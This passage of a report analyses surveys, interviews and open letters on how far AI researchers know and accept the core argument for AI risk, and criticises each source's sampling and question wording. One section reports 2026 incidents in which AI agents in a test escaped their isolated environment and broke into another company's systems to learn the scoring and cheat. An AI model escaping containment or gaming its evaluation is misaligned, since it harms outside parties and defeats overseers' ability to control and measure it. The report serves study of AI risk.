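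Woodside also thought the course should have included more counterarguments, such as Katja Grace's. This matters for interpreting the 44, because a student who has heard only one side may come away more worried and still be unable to answer the objections that Gates's interviewees raised. An exam question asking for the best objection to the core risk case, and a reply to it, would test this directly.

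Arkose instead asked researchers whether their call with it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Of the 52% who gave feedback straight after the call, 78% said it had. If none of the others would have agreed, that is 41% of everyone called. The answers don't show whether these researchers could now explain why an AI system might resist correction. Arkose often discussed grants with professors, so some may only have learned that there were grants for work they were already doing.

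## Academic researchers and company staff, 2025 and 2026

The people who build the most advanced AI systems are hard to survey. Even the ESPAI wave of December 2024 probably under-represents them. Most of what is known about them comes from interviews, an open letter and a series of videos. Two surveys published in 2025 cover researchers in general, most of them academics.

The date of each answer also matters, because in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. Only one of the surveys and interview studies below, a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, took place after that.

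### A survey of 4,260 researchers

A team at University College London surveyed AI researchers around the world in June and July 2024. The first report, *Visions, values, voices*, came out in March 2025, so AI Impacts dates the survey to 2025.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues collected 165,226 authors' names from AI papers posted on a preprint server since 2020, and invited 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. The list is much broader than the conference lists used for ESPAI, and includes social scientists who study AI and scientists who only use it as a tool. Of the respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations; 25% worked in the United States and 8% in China.

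O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5,318 people finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 of them. The results therefore describe about 4% of the researchers invited. AI Impacts complains that the team reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts has a stake in this, because the team's paper criticises its ESPAI survey, but the complaint is fair. The team itself assumes that the respondents are not perfectly representative.

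The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew the most attention, and 3,718 respondents answered it in their own words. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The table shows the four largest categories and the five that come closest to the core risk case.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
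| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report in their abstract that only 3% of researchers prioritise existential risks. That figure depends on how finely the team divided the answers. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, and the team classed this as disempowerment rather than existential risk. ESPAI's extinction question covers both. The last five rows of the table add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers may count in more than one row. Even 12% is only about half the share who mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

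The team also concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. This fits poorly with another of their results, in which 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define the term, so some of the 51% may have meant something modest by it. But people who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). Similarly, Gates's interviewees were more sympathetic to the risk arguments if they expected very general AI.

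### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

The 3% is a share of people and ESPAI's 5% is the median respondent's probability estimate, so neither figure refutes the other, though people sometimes compare them as if one did.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked for one main worry and AI Impacts asked for a probability, so their figures could differ even for the same researchers. Suppose 100 researchers each give AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or a permanent loss of control, but all name its use to spread lies as their main worry because they are almost certain it will happen. O'Donovan and colleagues would record 0% for existential risk, and AI Impacts would record a median of 5%. If instead four of the 100 put the risk at 90% and named it as their main worry, and the other 96 put it at zero, the figures would be 4% and a median of zero.

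The two teams also prompt people differently. ESPAI's question names extinction, so respondents have to consider it, while an open question brings out whatever comes to mind first. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read ESPAI's questions in 2023 and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. Some questions do ask for that assumption, but the general version of the extinction question does not.

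Question wording probably accounts for much of the contrast, because the ESPAI sample of December 2024 showed both patterns: a median risk estimate of 10%, and more concern about false information than about AI with badly set goals. A sceptic could still object that anyone who truly believed there was a 5% chance of human extinction would worry about that most. Perhaps many ESPAI respondents don't hold their 5% estimate very firmly, or perhaps people worry most about harms that are already happening and that they can picture.

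Neither question measures familiarity with AI risk arguments. A researcher who names human extinction has evidently heard of the idea, but one who names privacy may know the core risk case well. One respondent in the malicious use category wrote that they were not worried about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*. That person had heard some version of this concern, but the answer doesn't show whether it was the film's or Bostrom's.

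Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about alignment and control than about extinction itself. This suggested to her that the language of existential risk "seems to have caught on". It may have, but the team asked the question only once, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

Karanam also reports that the 3% figure was about the same in academia and industry, which is useful evidence against a general divide between the two. But most companies that employ AI researchers are not trying to build general AI, so the result is weak evidence about the few that are.

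### The AAAI survey

The AAAI, a scientific society, ran a smaller survey for a panel on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder, the panel's 24 researchers worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and just over half were in North America.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite two of its results. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

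The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) used the first result to contrast researchers with company leaders, who were predicting that AI would soon outstrip people. The contrast is real, but it concerns a particular route to general AI, building bigger language models. A researcher could doubt that route and still expect someone to find another that works. This is one possible explanation for why 76% doubted the current approach while 51% of the London team's respondents called general AI inevitable.

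The second result is even weaker evidence that respondents know the core argument for AI risk. Nearly any engineer wants an acceptable balance of risks and benefits in a product. Respondents on the panel chose between two priorities, and they could pick the first without having heard of instrumental convergence.

### Interviews about automating AI research

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, who had surveyed 111 experts the year before, interviewed 25 researchers about a different argument. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report the results in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The argument is that AI systems will become able to do AI research and will build better successors, and that progress will then speed up until people can no longer follow it, a process usually called an intelligence explosion.

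The worry about an intelligence explosion overlaps with the core risk case but is a different argument. Someone can fear an intelligence explosion because it would give one company or country enormous power, even if every system did exactly what its makers intended. For someone who already accepts the core risk case, the prospect of an intelligence explosion is a reason to think there will be little time to correct a mistake.

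Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. The 25 who agreed were:

- seven current and four former research scientists at the companies the study calls "frontier" (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI)
- nine academics, from PhD students to professors
- three people from elsewhere in industry
- two from non-profits

Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their reasons were mostly about speed. In 18 interviews people said it would amplify every other risk, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six mentioned the concentration of power and six the loss of jobs or of human relevance. Field and colleagues don't list agents that resist correction among the common reasons, although "every other risk" may include them. The interviews therefore don't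 show that all 20 accept the core risk case.

Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path, in which AI gets better at coding and then at the rest of their job, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with an idea that changes a field, partly because even experts can rarely recognise such an idea in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does, and one company researcher expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

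Academics and company staff also differed in how much they discussed the subject. All the company participants said they discussed it regularly at work, and some said their leaders encouraged this. Academics often said they had given it little thought. "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem," said one PhD student. Another said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher found it ironic that academics seemed less informed than many members of the public.

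Participants offered several explanations for the difference between the two groups. Company staff have watched systems improve firsthand and have seen earlier objections fail. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises. People who believe in general AI also tend to leave universities for the companies, so the companies may be attracting people who already believe in it as well as persuading others. Sceptics added that a company that depends on investors has a reason to exaggerate.

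The sample was too small and too far from random to estimate a percentage for either group. All seven company researchers discussed the argument at work, but even a random sample of seven could produce that result if the true share were about 60%. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from the MATS fellowship, which may have brought in company staff who were unusually interested in safety.

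The selection of academics probably worked the other way. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers using phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", and others at workshops on closely related subjects. If even these academics had thought little about an intelligence explosion, academics who work on medical images or faster optimisation had probably thought about it less. The gap between the typical academic and the typical OpenAI researcher could easily be wider than the interviews suggest.

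Two details of the method are also reasons for caution. Field alone did the main analysis of the transcripts. The team also had Claude classify the transcripts for the charts of who held which view, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the companies in the study.

The interviewers' one question about prior knowledge was whether participants had read *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superintelligence. They described the scenario to those who hadn't. Field and colleagues don't report how many had read it, which would have been a small but direct measure of familiarity.

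### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to a summary of their findings by the Czech technology site SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

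Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models. Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports that Anthropic disclosed a similar incident.

The attack illustrates only part of the core risk case. The agents pursued a score in a way their makers did not intend, like the boat in the racing game, and broke into other systems to do so. That illustrates the alignment problem and, on a small scale, instrumental convergence, but it does not show that people would permanently lose control. Researchers who followed the news learned of a striking case that the argument's supporters can cite, but they could have done so without learning the argument's six steps.

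### The employees' letter and the filmed interviews

Also in July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories, who included company co-founders, urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown so that developers could make AI more safely, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*

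In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* lists others who supported Coxon, including Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and wrote that "many researchers" believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

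Turner may well be right, but his job had been to think about how to prevent such a disaster. People in that job mostly talk to others who share the worry and meet far fewer who have never considered it.

The non-profit Palisade Research then published filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of the same three companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also at Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

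Palisade says that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The first 12 interviews are also a selection from the 22 it recorded. Those 12 interviewees include one former Anthropic employee and no current ones.

If a company employs 2,000 researchers and 200 of them sign a letter that sets out the core risk case, at least 10% of its researchers know the argument, assuming the signers read the letter. The true share could be anything from 10% to 100%, because those who didn't sign may know it too. Some of the other 1,800 may never have heard the argument. Others may know it and reject it, accept it but oppose a slowdown, fear for their careers, or have missed the email. Another 200 signatures would raise the minimum to 20%, even if nobody at the company had learned anything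 new.

Even the minimum depends on what people signed. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for a policy, and an employee could support a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment. In the filmed interviews, people explain themselves, so a viewer can check whether a speaker knows the argument. The interviews show that some people at the leading companies know it, take it seriously and will say so in public.

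Public statements like these can also spread the argument. In the same article, the Los Angeles Times told general readers that AI might pursue its goals in dangerous ways, seek resources and avoid being shut down. By September 2026, a machine learning researcher could read much of the core argument for AI risk in a daily newspaper, but the article is not evidence of how many did.

By then, academics and company staff were also writing about the risks together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from universities, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and from companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Some very prominent academics have thought hard about the argument, whether or not their colleagues have.

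### The survey reported in November 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Judging by the figures and the date, this appears to be a survey by the online publication Cybernews.

The Romanian site Playtech gives a fuller account in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It reports that Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including preprints. About 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. Playtech does not give a response rate or explain how Cybernews found the participants. It reports the questions in Romanian, so the wording here is a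 translation.

On the pace of development, 39.2% wanted to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. These percentages are consistent with 102 answers, of which 56 (55%) were for slowing or pausing. The 95% interval is roughly 45% to 65%, so "more than half" would be uncertain even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random. "Stopping" is also too strong a word for a temporary pause.

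Respondents also chose the greatest risk of the next ten years:

| Greatest risk | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Misuse by people, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | 37.9% |
| Structural effects, such as concentrated power or economic disruption | 28.2% |
| Misaligned systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend | 20.4% |

Most of the difference between the 20.4% and the 4.0% who named alignment and control in 2024 could come from the question format. Cybernews's respondents seem to have chosen from a short list that included misalignment, whereas the London team let people come up with their own answers and then sorted them into 51 categories. Misuse came first in both surveys.

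Among respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. That is about three times the share who put misalignment first. As in Field's interviews, many people who take the risk from self-improving AI seriously evidently have a danger other than misalignment in mind, or think misalignment is real but not the greatest risk.

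Playtech reports no results on familiarity with AI risk arguments. The poll shows what 103 researchers thought about the pace and risks of AI, and a respondent who had never heard of misalignment before October 2026 could have chosen it because the description sounded worrying.

### Answers before and after the incidents

| Source | When people answered | Who they were |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 researchers, mostly academics |
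| AAAI panel | By March 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former staff of leading AI companies |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Company employees who chose to sign |
| Palisade Research | Published after early September 2026 | 12 current and former company employees |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 researchers |

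The attack on Hugging Face cannot have influenced anyone in the first three rows. It may have influenced employees who signed the letter, which dates from the same month, but some may have signed before they knew about the attack.

The first and last rows are not directly comparable, because the surveys asked different questions. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in 2024, four in ten of the London team's respondents thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% thought it should. In 2026, 55% of Cybernews's respondents wanted a slowdown or a pause. A person content with the current pace could reject "as quickly as possible" in 2024 and oppose a slowdown in 2026 without changing their mind. The two groups also differed in size, in where they came from and probably in how they were recruited.

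Opinion may have shifted after July 2026, and some researchers have probably learned more about the core argument for AI risk. If AI Impacts repeated its December 2024 questions, the answers would show only whether risk estimates had risen, not whether more researchers knew the argument.
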